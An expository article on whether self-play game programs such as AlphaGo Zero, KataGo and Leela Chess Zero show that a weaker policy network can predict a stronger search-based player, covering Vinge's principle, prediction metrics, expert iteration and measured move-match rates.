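# Self-play bootstrapping and the prediction of an external, smarter opponent

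## Why game programs seem to show that a weaker agent can predict a stronger one

*Vinge's Principle*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia much of which is about AI safety, states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who once tried to tell the story of the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

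The usual illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A person who could predict Deep Blue's exact move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict its exact move in every position.

Programs that learn by playing against themselves seem to contradict this. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, contains a neural network that plays far worse on its own than the complete program does. Yet much of the network's training consists of learning to predict the complete program's moves. If the network can learn this, perhaps people or weaker AI systems can learn to predict a smarter agent too.

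### How much the principle rules out

The Deep Blue argument is sound but narrower than it first appears. It rules out only a weaker player who knows the stronger player's exact move in every position, in time to use it. Arbital's entry adds the words "without machine aid", and a reader's comment below it shows why they are needed. The reader asks whether someone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. In theory someone could, but it would take an extremely long time, and that person would be playing at Deep Blue's strength for that game. The principle is therefore about agents with limited computing power and time.

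A smarter opponent can surprise a weaker one with better moves only in some domains. In tic-tac-toe, an adult already knows the best play, so no greater intelligence can surprise them with a better move. The Alignment Forum entry *Rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to our own intelligence, when its space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best ones, and when what we know of its mechanics does not easily let us rule events out. The entry arranges examples on a scale from tic-tac-toe through chess and Go to the human brain, the internet and the real world. Chess and Go are near the simple end of that scale, so a result from Go may not hold in richer domains.

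Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, restates the principle as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, the person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. The proof works only if "accurately" means predicting every decision, and Yampolskiy grants that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. He also offers a rule of thumb that the predictor's surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. The proof does not support this rule, which is a separate empirical claim that game programs offer one way to test.

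An agent that is hard to predict also isn't necessarily smarter than its predictor. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an AI system could be less competent than humans overall and still be hard for them to predict, because it searches a part of the space that humans handle badly. So when a forecaster predicts a strong player poorly, the player's strength is only one possible explanation.

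### Moves, probabilities and outcomes

"Predicting a player" can mean naming their next move, giving a probability for each legal move, or forecasting how the game will end. A forecaster can be good at one of these and bad at another.

The natural measure of exact move prediction is move-match accuracy, the share of positions in which the player chooses the move the predictor considers most probable. Even a high accuracy falls far short of the level at which the Deep Blue argument applies. A predictor that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will predict every one of a player's moves in about 1.5% of forty-move games.

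A forecaster's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 5% of the moves it rates at 5% get played. This is a weak requirement. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of a position in which Deep Blue has 20 legal moves. A forecaster who assigns 5% to each move is guaranteed to be calibrated, even without knowing which moves are good, because exactly one of the twenty will be played. A commenter under Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) makes the same point with a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, for which a forecast of 50% heads and 50% tails also counts as calibrated.

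Log loss distinguishes an informative forecast from an empty one. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gives 5% to each of twenty moves has a loss of 3.00 in every position. A forecaster who puts 50% on a favourite move, divides the rest evenly among the other nineteen, and is right about the favourite half the time is also calibrated, but has an average loss of about 2.17. A forecaster who is always certain and always right has a loss of zero, but being certain and wrong even once makes the loss infinite. Log loss also detects overconfidence that move-match accuracy misses. Two predictors with the same favourite in every position have the same accuracy, even if one gives its favourites far too much probability.

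Even excellent move probabilities leave out some of what a person believes about a stronger player. Arbital's example is an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities that a given person would have assigned to Deep Blue's moves. The person's forecast for the two programs is identical in any single position, but the expected results are very different. Someone who is unsure what Deep Blue will do has to leave a little probability on blunders, and RandomBlue will sometimes play them. If the blunders add up to 1% per move, RandomBlue will make at least one in about a third of forty-move games. An unexpected move from Deep Blue also suggests that it has found something good, so the person should expect a worse result than before, whereas an unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad move picked by chance.

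Predicting an outcome can be easy even when predicting the moves that lead to it is impossible. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is better than some ordinary grandmaster, given that a weak player would guess the same move for both. He answers that the belief is a prediction about who will win. He compares it to riding to the airport with a friend through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict the turns but confidently expects to arrive. This prediction depends on both knowing where the friend wants to go and trusting the friend to know the way.

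### The apparent counterexample

These game programs have two main parts, a policy network and search. The policy network is a neural network that takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move, with no lookahead. Search tries out sequences of moves before choosing one. The programs mostly use Monte Carlo tree search, which starts from the moves that the policy network rates most probable, follows them into later positions, uses a network to estimate who is winning there, and gives more visits to the lines that turn out well. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes this as a challenge to the network's first impression, since search may find a strong reply to a promising move or a better position after a less obvious one. Each move's share of the visits is the search target, which training uses as the label for the network to predict.

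Elo is the usual scale for playing strength. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 75%. Ratings are comparable only within one pool of players. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) cites a chess program without search that was rated 2895 against humans in online blitz but 2299 in a tournament of chess engines.

With these terms the argument takes four steps.

1. A policy network playing without lookahead is a much weaker player than the same network combined with search.
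2. Training adjusts the network to predict the choices of that stronger player.
3. After training, the network predicts them fairly well.
4. So a weaker agent can predict a stronger one.

There is little dispute about the first step, that a game program is weaker without lookahead. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, in the same tournament. "Without lookahead" here means only without a separate search procedure, since a network can learn to look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, represents good future moves internally, and that its output depends on those representations in some positions. *The Algorithm Is Not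 the Behavior* (2025) describes learned priors overriding the lookahead in a chess network, so learned lookahead does not always decide the move.

The second step just describes the method. Silver and colleagues report training the network to predict the program's own move selections and the winner of its games. The practice is still current, since the released Leela network that *Beyond Search-Imitation* starts from also learned to match a search's visit counts.

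The third step does not follow from the second. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that predicting a particular output generally takes more intelligence than producing a realistic one. His example is a text that lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes themselves. Anyone can write this text by choosing the primes and multiplying them, but a language model must factor the product to predict the primes, and Yudkowsky expects it to fail. Commenters dispute whether he has shown that the prediction task as a whole is harder than being a human. Regardless of that dispute, the example shows that a training process can require predictions that the predictor will never manage to make. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a policy network manages to predict its search.

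There is at least indirect evidence that a policy network can partly learn to predict the search. Jenner and colleagues report that an online player using only Leela's policy network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, clearly below the best humans and far above most amateurs. A network that had learned nothing from the search would be unlikely to play that well. Eric Jang, who rebuilt the older program AlphaGo, says in *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026) that he has always found it mysterious how a ten-layer network can stand in for a simulation that runs so deep into the game.

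Playing strength is a poor measure of how well a program predicts moves. Silver and colleagues trained a second network, of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, on the moves of human experts. It predicted human professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but it lost to AlphaGo Zero after that program's first day of training. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that the original AlphaGo's policy network, using no search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program that does search. DeepMind had refined that network by rewarding it for winning, not for predicting Pachi's moves.

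If the third step holds anyway, the fourth is true of at least one weaker agent and one stronger one. This is compatible with Vinge's principle, which rules out only exact prediction. The disagreement is over whether we can infer from this pair that the same is true of weaker and stronger agents in general.

The people who have described the training this way mostly had other purposes. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the predictor a "weak" policy and describes it as chasing a moving target, since the search improves whenever the network does. He was proposing a way to build AI systems that are both powerful and aligned, and did not offer the program as a counterexample to Vinge. In the Go forum thread *On the accuracy of winrates*, the user dfan explains that the network is trained to emulate a stronger bot "which consists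 of itself armed with tree search" and so always lags a little behind that bot.

### The objection

Dfan's explanation already contains the main reason for doubt, which is that the stronger player is the weaker one plus a search procedure. The search starts from the network's preferences and relies on the network's evaluations of the positions it reaches, so a good deal of what the network has to predict is its own output, processed by the search. DeepMind's Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, say that the program "becomes its own teacher".

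The search is also always available, so whoever runs the training can use it to label as many positions as the network needs. Each label is the move that the predicted player chooses in that position. AlphaGo Zero's first training run produced 4.9 million games of labelled positions in about three days.

The network and the search also share the exact, complete rules of Go. A commenter on Christiano's post observes that the network can even act as the environment by choosing the opponent's moves, and that somebody eventually wins the game, which keeps the network's preferences from drifting away from reality. The commenter later withdrew the comparison with Christiano's own scheme, but someone who replied agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than that scheme in general. When the network chooses the opponent's moves, it uses a self-model, which assumes that the other player chooses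 as it would. This assumption is correct in self-play because the other player is the same program.

An external opponent is an agent whose choices do not depend on the predictor's own network or search. It may have learned from different experience and may know facts about the world that the predictor doesn't. It may show its choices rarely, or only in situations it has picked. It may also gain from being hard to predict, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search gains nothing from misleading the network.

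Yampolskiy notes that the developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, did not know which move their program would make at each turn, only that it would try to win. AlphaZero's engineers at DeepMind had written the code and knew its goal, but they had not trained on an enormous number of the program's choices, as its network had. Being weaker than the program therefore cannot by itself explain why the network could predict its moves and the engineers could not.

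Researchers can test which of the network's advantages matter for prediction by removing them one at a time. They can have a network predict a strong player that somebody else built, limit its labelled positions, withhold the rules, pair it with a partner whose conventions differ from its own, or let the opponent gain from being unpredictable. An advantage was needed in that setting if prediction collapses without it, and not needed if move-match accuracy and log loss hardly change. Such tests can understate the difficulty, because one advantage may make up for the loss of another. A predictor with plenty of labelled positions may not need to resemble the player it predicts, and one that closely resembles the player may need few labelled positions. A predictor could lose both advantages at once when it faces a smarter, uncooperative agent that somebody else built.

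## How expert iteration makes the stronger player that its network predicts

AlphaGo Zero's training is an example of expert iteration, a loop in which a policy network guides a search, learns to predict the search's choices, and then guides a stronger search. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) named the method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and developed it for the board game Hex, independently of DeepMind. They call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. In ordinary imitation learning, a program copies an existing expert, such as a human player. Expert iteration instead builds its expert by using the apprentice network to guide the search.

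### The loop, line by line

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. The algorithm has six steps.

1. Start with an initial policy network.
2. Build a search that uses this network.
3. Let the network play against itself, and collect positions from the games.
4. Run the search in each of these positions and record its choice as the label.
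5. Train a new network to predict the labels.
6. Build a new search that uses the new network, and return to step 3.

Step 4 takes most of the running time, because the search is orders of magnitude slower than the network evaluations that training requires. Anthony and colleagues tried two kinds of label, the move the search chose and the search target, which is each move's share of the search's visits. The two networks predicted the search's move about equally often, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo stronger. Training on visit shares penalises a network less for confusing two moves that the search found nearly equal, so the network can trade accuracy there for accuracy in positions where the choice matters. Visit shares also rate the moves that the search did not choose, and later searches need those ratings.

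Step 6 separates expert iteration from imitation. The new search adds a bonus to each move's score. The bonus is proportional to the network's probability for that move and shrinks as the move collects visits. In Hex, a search with this bonus won 97% of its games against the same search without a network. The network evaluations halved the search's speed, but a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original plain search. Without step 6, the labels would always come from the same player, and the online version of the algorithm, which keeps its old labels, would reduce to an existing imitation method called DAgger. When the search was updated this way, later networks playing without search comfortably beat the searches from earlier in training.

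Progress in each round therefore depends on how much stronger the search is than the network and how much of that difference the new network learns.

### AlphaGo Zero's version

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position s and returns two things. One is p, a probability for each legal move, and the other is v, an estimate of the result on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The search then runs many simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move a with the highest value of Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where

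U(s,a) = c_puct · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a. P(s,a), the prior, is the network's probability for that move. N(s,a) is the move's visit count so far, and the sum runs over all legal moves b. The constant c_puct sets how much the search explores. U is large for moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks as a move's visits accumulate, so the choice of move gradually comes to depend more on Q.

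When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it once to give v. The program averages v into the Q of every move on the path and adds one to each move's visit count, N. After the last simulation, the program gives each move a search probability π proportional to N^(1/τ), where τ is called the temperature. At τ = 1 the probabilities equal the visit shares, and as τ approaches zero nearly all the probability goes to the most visited move. During training, AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each game, for variety, and a temperature near zero after that. It also mixed random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the priors at the current position so that the search might try any move.

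Here the search plays the games as well as labelling them, whereas in the Hex program the network played and the search only labelled. Once a game ends, each of its positions has a search target π and a result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises errors in forecasting the result. The second is the cross-entropy, which is the sum over moves of each move's search probability times the network's log loss if that move were played. The third is a small penalty on large weights, with c = 0.0001, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training data.

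Silver and colleagues tested whether each new network was an improvement before using it to generate games. Combined with search, it had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best player. The best player then generated the next 25,000 games, and the network was trained on positions from the most recent 500,000 games.

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games, using 1,600 simulations per move, which took roughly 0.4 seconds. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the run produced around a billion labelled positions and used around 1.6 trillion simulations. The network trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions each. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it won a match against AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. Anthony and colleagues put AlphaGo Zero's training computation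 at about 100,000 times their own.

### One update in numbers

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a 100-visit search visits them 20, 70 and 10 times, the search target at τ = 1 is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, which makes B the most likely move instead of A.

The cross-entropy is

0.2 × 0.511 + 0.7 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 1.175,

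where 0.511, 1.204 and 2.303 are the log losses for the three moves. Training cannot bring this to zero. Even a network that returned exactly 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 would have a cross-entropy of 0.802, because the target itself is spread over three moves. This minimum is the target's entropy. The other 0.373 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the network's probabilities. It measures the search gap, the difference between the network's move probabilities and those of the search it guides, and it is the part that training can close.

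A neural network computes a raw score for each move and then converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to each raw score is the network's probability minus the target's, which here is +0.4 for A, −0.4 for B and 0 for C. Training therefore lowers A's score, raises B's and leaves C's unchanged. If one step changed A's and B's scores by 0.4 each, the new probabilities would be about 0.42, 0.47 and 0.11, and the gap would fall from 0.373 to 0.122. Real training changes weights that all positions share, so the probabilities in a single position usually change less than this, and progress in one position can undo progress in another.

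### A target that depends on its predictor

The visit counts also show how much of the target comes from the network. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that the moves' search scores approach each other as a search goes on. With c_puct = 1.5, the value in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, U at the end of the example search is about 0.43 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.14 for C. If the total scores are equal, the average value Q must be about 0.37 higher for B than for A, and about 0.07 higher for B than for C. So C's average value was much higher than A's, but A still got twice as many visits because the network had rated it so highly.

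*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) generalises this observation. The visit shares approximate the move probabilities that maximise expected value minus a penalty for departing from the network's probabilities.

Silver and colleagues write the search as a function of the position and the weights. Anyone who has the weights and the rules can compute the label for any position, including positions that no game has reached. Random noise changes the result slightly, but whoever runs the program knows how the noise is distributed. An external opponent's choices also depend on the position, but the predictor does not have the function that produces them.

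The number of simulations controls how far the target is from the network's own prediction. If the search in the example ran for 10,000 visits and the values of the three moves stayed the same, the selection rule would split the visits about 2%, 96% and 2%, and the gap would grow from 0.373 to about 1.00. In practice, a deeper search would also revise the values. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* compared searches of different depths using one fixed chess network. A 600-visit search chose the same move as a 10,000-visit search in only 72.4% of positions. The engineer therefore chooses which stronger player the network learns to predict by setting the number of simulations.

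The target also changes when the network changes. After the training step above, the network gives the three moves probabilities of 0.42, 0.47 and 0.11. If the program searched the same position again, with the same values and 100 visits, the new priors would change the visit counts from 20, 70 and 10 to about 13, 78 and 9. The network is now 0.122 from the old target but about 0.23 from the new one. Training toward a changing target is useful as long as each new target plays better than the last.

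### Why the loop stalls

If the search returns exactly the network's own probabilities, the slope in the worked update is zero for every move, and the network learns nothing about which moves to play. This can happen when the network plays perfectly, but it can also happen when the network is wrong. Worse, the search can return different probabilities that are also wrong.

The loop needs a policy improvement operator. In the standard definition, given by Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, this operator takes any policy that is not yet optimal and returns one whose expected result is at least as good from every position and better from at least one. Silver and colleagues describe their search as a powerful operator of this kind, but a search that relies on a learned value estimate is not guaranteed to be one. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for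 Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) says that improvement requires value estimates that are accurate enough for the current policy, and that these are slow to learn because results are scarce. A game of 200 moves provides 200 search targets but only one result. Oren and colleagues propose an operator that gives less weight to a move's estimated advantage when the estimate is more uncertain, and they report better aggregate performance in tests that included 9×9 Go and chess.

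In solved games, researchers can measure how far a stalled training loop remains from perfect play. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Connect Four and Chomp and checked its moves against perfect solvers. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the top-left corner loses. The program played perfectly in the test games on square boards, but on a 10×11 board only 47% of its moves were optimal. In Connect Four, 79% of its moves were optimal, and each of 60 games contained at least one mistake. The network's policy loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Kong and colleagues explain that the network's errors enter the search, which then produces faulty labels for training the next network.

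They then added the solver's moves as extra labels and left the search and the self-play unchanged. On the 10×11 board, all 60 test games became perfect. The network's capacity therefore cannot have been the main obstacle there, since a similar network could learn the right moves from a solver outside the self-play loop. The program still made mistakes in other tests. It chose an optimal move in 29 of 35 randomly sampled positions on that board, and in Connect Four its share of optimal moves rose only to 85%.

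Errors in the labels can also reinforce themselves. An earlier version of the program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* saved computation by searching very long endings only briefly and leaving them out of training. The network then failed to learn how to finish won games, so more games reached the maximum length without a result. The program labelled these games with the estimate from a shallow search, which made the network worse. At the worst point, more than a third of new training positions had such labels.

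### Gumbel AlphaZero and small search budgets

With few simulations, a search can make the network's choices worse even when every value estimate is correct. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves worth 0, 0 and 1, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Picking a move at random with these probabilities scores 0.2 on average. If the search instead uses two simulations on the two most probable moves and plays the better one, it always scores 0, because it never tries the third move. A network trained on this search would learn to stop choosing the best move.

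Their program, Gumbel AlphaZero, changes how the search picks its candidates. It adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each move's raw score and considers the moves with the highest totals. This amounts to drawing moves without replacement according to the network's probabilities, so the search sometimes considers an unlikely move. After evaluating the candidates, the program plays the one with the highest sum of raw score, random number and an increasing function of its value.

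A short proof shows that this improves on the network. Without the value term, choosing the move with the highest total is the same as sampling a move from the network's probabilities. If the random numbers stay the same, adding the value term can only switch the choice to a move that is at least as good. In the example, the program considers the winning move about 49% of the time, so the expected result is between 0.2 and 0.49, depending on how heavily the program weights values. The proof assumes that the values are correct, so the method removes one cause of stalling but not the errors that Kong and colleagues found.

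When more simulations are available, Gumbel AlphaZero uses Sequential Halving. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, for example, it visits all the candidates equally often, discards the worse half, and repeats until one is left.

Gumbel AlphaZero also changes the training target. AlphaZero's visit shares give little information about moves that the search never tried. Gumbel AlphaZero instead raises the scores of visited moves that turned out better than the network's average, lowers the scores of those that turned out worse, and treats unvisited moves as average. Danihelka and colleagues tested the method on 9×9 Go with MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns a model of the game. The ordinary version failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. With hundreds of simulations, the Gumbel version did about as well as the ordinary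 one or better.

### Search depth against number of labels

With a fixed amount of computation, a program can produce a few labels from deep searches or many from shallow ones. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for ordinary AlphaZero on 9×9 Go in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. They varied the simulations per move while holding the total number of simulator evaluations constant. For example, 800 million evaluations produce about 100 million labels at 8 simulations each, but only 12.5 million at 64. The table gives the trained program's win rate against a fixed opponent.

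| Simulations per move | Win rate after 800 million evaluations | Win rate after 4,800 million evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 18% |
| 4 | 61% | 85% |
| 8 | 69% | 86% |
| 16 | 57% | 89% |
| 32 | 34% | 83% |
| 64 | 15% | 72% |

With two simulations, the program stopped improving at around 18%, so extra labels did not compensate for a search that barely improved on the network. With 64, it was still improving when the budget ran out. The best depth rose from 8 to 16 as the budget grew, which suggests that deeper search helps more once labels are plentiful. On the full 19×19 board, the program learned fastest with 16 simulations, out of four settings tested, whereas AlphaGo Zero used 1,600. These results seem to conflict with MuZero's failure at 16 simulations, which was also on 9×9 Go. The two programs differ in several ways, so probably no single minimum depth applies to every program.

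The final program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* trained for two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, which cost $43.20 to rent. It played 3.25 million games, and its search increased from 300 to 600 visits per move during training. Smaller searches produced games quickly early on, but deeper searches were needed to correct the network as it grew stronger.

The same project tried to save computation by searching each position only as much as it seemed to need. A trained predictor estimated where more visits would change the result, and the program moved visits to those positions. With about the same total computation, the labels were closer on average to those of a very deep search, but the networks trained on them were 60 to 100 Elo weaker. More than a third of the positions had received only about 36% of the usual search, and their labels were close to what the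 network already predicted. Even when accurate, these labels probably gave the network little or nothing new to learn. The final program instead searched every recorded move to the same depth and trained more often on positions where the search had changed the network's probabilities the most.

Two other studies from 2026 cast doubt on whether the loop needs a tree search. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained a network only to estimate values, by looking one move ahead and copying the value of the best result. In Connect Four and on a small Hex board, its values were more accurate than those of their AlphaZero program, and training took much less computation. Tree search during play still helped turn those values into strong moves.

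Ota and colleagues kept the policy network but replaced the search with a formula. Their network estimates a value for every move, and the formula uses these values to set a training target that raises the probability of high-value moves while penalising large departures from the current policy. On 9×9 Go, this method reached an 89% win rate after 800 million evaluations. AlphaZero's best setting needed four to five times as many evaluations to match it. They caution that this shows the method learns faster, not that it plays better when computing power is abundant. The method also brings the predictor closer to what it predicts, since each target is now computed by a fixed formula from the network's own outputs.

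## How closely the network predicts its own search

In expert iteration the predictor has nearly every advantage, so its accuracy there is a benchmark for harder cases.

### Imitating a search in Hex

Anthony and colleagues measured how well a network predicted a tree search before they added the network to the search. They trained it to imitate a plain tree search on a 9×9 Hex board, with 10,000 simulations per move. This search contained no network, so the first target did not depend on the predictor. The researchers could still run the search on any position.

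The first training set had 100,000 positions, each from a different game. A network trained on the search's chosen moves then predicted the search's choice with 47.0% accuracy, and one trained on visit shares did so with 47.7% accuracy. The paper calls these figures prediction "errors", but they must be accuracies because the corresponding top-3 figures are higher, at 65.4% and 65.7%. The top-3 figures measure how often the search's choice was among the network's three most probable moves. Those three include its most probable move, so a top-3 error can't be higher than a top-1 error.

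The network's top move matched the search's choice in 47% of positions, far better than guessing on a board that has 81 legal moves when empty. But in about a third of positions, the search chose a move outside the network's top three. Some mismatches are unavoidable. The search evaluates positions by playing random moves to the end of the game, so two runs on the same position can choose different moves.

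The researchers then added three more batches of 100,000 labelled positions, taken from games played by the latest network so that it would train on the kinds of positions it reached itself. This added 120 Elo. The final network, playing without search, won 87 of 162 games (54%) against the search it had imitated. With so few games, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 46% and 61%, so the two players were roughly equal. By contrast, Anthony and colleagues cite earlier work on Atari games in which a network fell well short of its search even with 800,000 labelled moves.

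The 47% figures are for the earlier networks, and the final network was probably more accurate. The earlier network trained on visit shares chose a different move from the search in about half of all positions, yet it was only about 95 Elo weaker, which corresponds to an expected score of about 37% against the search.

The equality did not last either, because the network had caught up with a fixed target, the plain search, and its next target was again much stronger. The next search, guided by this network, was about 600 Elo stronger than the plain search, based on the 97% win rate in the previous section.

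### KataGo and a 100,000-visit search

KataGo is an open-source Go program that trains by self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. In *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go*, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020) compared its network's top move with the top move of a 100,000-visit search guided by the same network. Their "hit rate" is the share of positions in which the two moves match. This is the network's move-match accuracy in predicting its own search.

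KataGo's final 40-block network, the largest tested, agreed with its own search in 64% of positions in a famous game from 1846, 58% in the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, and 61% in both a 2019 title match and an amateur game. Across the four games, it agreed in 588 of roughly 960 positions, or 61%. An early version of a network half that size agreed with its own search in 57%. Each network guided the search it was compared with, so a better network also had to predict a stronger player. In the amateur game, the final networks agreed with their searches slightly less often than the early ones did.

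Moves within one game are related, so four games are a small sample. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen also picked one random position from each of 915 games between strong amateurs and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's probabilities and the search's. This divergence was smaller on average for the final 40-block network than for an early 20-block one, but its most extreme values were higher.

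A hit rate of about 60% may be less impressive than it looks, because many Go positions have one nearly forced move that a decent player can predict without knowing much about the opponent. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen note that their percentages are similar to the first AlphaGo network's accuracy in predicting human experts' moves.

The test was also harder than the task KataGo's network had trained for. The full searches in its training used 600 visits at first, then 1,000 and later 1,500, according to a message from KataGo's developer, David Wu, quoted in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). A 100,000-visit search uses more than sixty times as many visits as any of these. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, even a perfect copy of the 600-visit search would have missed the 10,000-visit search's choice in more than a quarter of positions. Some of KataGo's misses probably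 also come from the difference between shorter and longer searches, rather than from a failure to learn its training targets.

### How much strength the search adds

The network's approximate prediction of its search is notable because, as the table shows, the network is much weaker than the search. The AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero ratings come from a chess tournament in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), with 400 games between each pair of players. These ratings share a scale, but AlphaGo Zero's are on a different one. The KataGo figures are estimates from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, on a scale of human professional ratings.

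| Program | Search per move | Elo without search | Elo with search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5 seconds | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| KataGo | 512 simulations | about 2,740 | about 4,500 | about 1,760 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 400 simulations | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |

By the Elo formula, Leela's network would score about 4% against Leela with search, and AlphaZero's network about 2% against AlphaZero with search. AlphaGo Zero's network would score about one point in 200,000 games against AlphaGo Zero with search, though this is an extrapolation, because ratings so far apart depend on results against players in between.

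The KataGo estimate also links several programs through their results against each other, assuming that their Elo differences add up. It puts the network without search at the level of a weak professional, and the program with 512 simulations more than 600 Elo points above the best human. Combined with the hit rates, this means that a network of roughly weak professional strength can predict a far superhuman player's first choice about three times in five.

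These differences depend on how long the search runs. The chess network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* is rated 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The first 100 simulations add about 800 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds fewer than 140.

More training does not seem to close the gap between the network and its search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* plots the ratings of several KataGo networks against the number of visits. The curves have similar shapes, but better networks have higher curves. Training therefore raises the strength of the network and of its search by similar amounts.

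### Why accuracy and strength come apart

In Hex, a network that often disagreed with its search played about as well as the search. One reason is that many positions have several good moves. Ruoss and colleagues show a chess position in which one move forces checkmate in three and another forces it in five. Predicting the wrong one counts as an error, even though either move wins.

The other reason is that a few positions decide most games. Suppose a predictor matches a strong player's moves 98% of the time, and every miss is a blunder that loses the game. If the errors are independent, a player that follows its predictions will blunder in about 55% of forty-move games. A predictor that matches only half of the strong player's moves, but otherwise always chooses an equally good alternative, would play just as well as the strong player. Move-match accuracy counts all misses equally, whether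 or not they lose the game.

Each chess puzzle has one clearly winning line, so puzzles isolate positions where the choice of move matters. Ruoss and colleagues tested both AlphaZero's and Leela's policy networks on 10,000 puzzles. AlphaZero's solved 56.1% without search and 95.6% with it, while Leela's solved 88.6% without search and 99.6% with it.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move is ranked first at an intermediate layer of Leela's network but not in its final output. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on these positions, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move, even though the network's final output ranked another move first. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's own value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it ranked first, so evaluating the two resulting positions would usually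 have been enough to correct the choice.

The researchers selected these puzzles because the network fails them, so the puzzles do not show how often it fails in ordinary games. But the failures have a pattern. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and the network prefers a quiet move in 68.3%. When they altered the network's internal activity to reduce its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The researchers think these positions most likely never occurred in training and that the network applied a preference for safety that works in most games. If so, its predictions are least reliable when the search finds a strong move that goes against usually sound principles. A stronger player is also most likely to surprise a weaker one with such moves.

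When the network prefers the wrong move, it often still gives the right one a substantial probability. *Beyond Search-Imitation* tested a newer Leela network, also without search, on 100,000 puzzles containing 231,739 positions where it had to find a move. It chose wrongly in 6,840 of them, but in 71% of those the solution was its second choice. In three quarters of the misses it gave the solution a probability of at least 15%, which is a log loss of 1.9 or less. Move-match accuracy counts these misses the same as those where the network gave the solution almost no probability.

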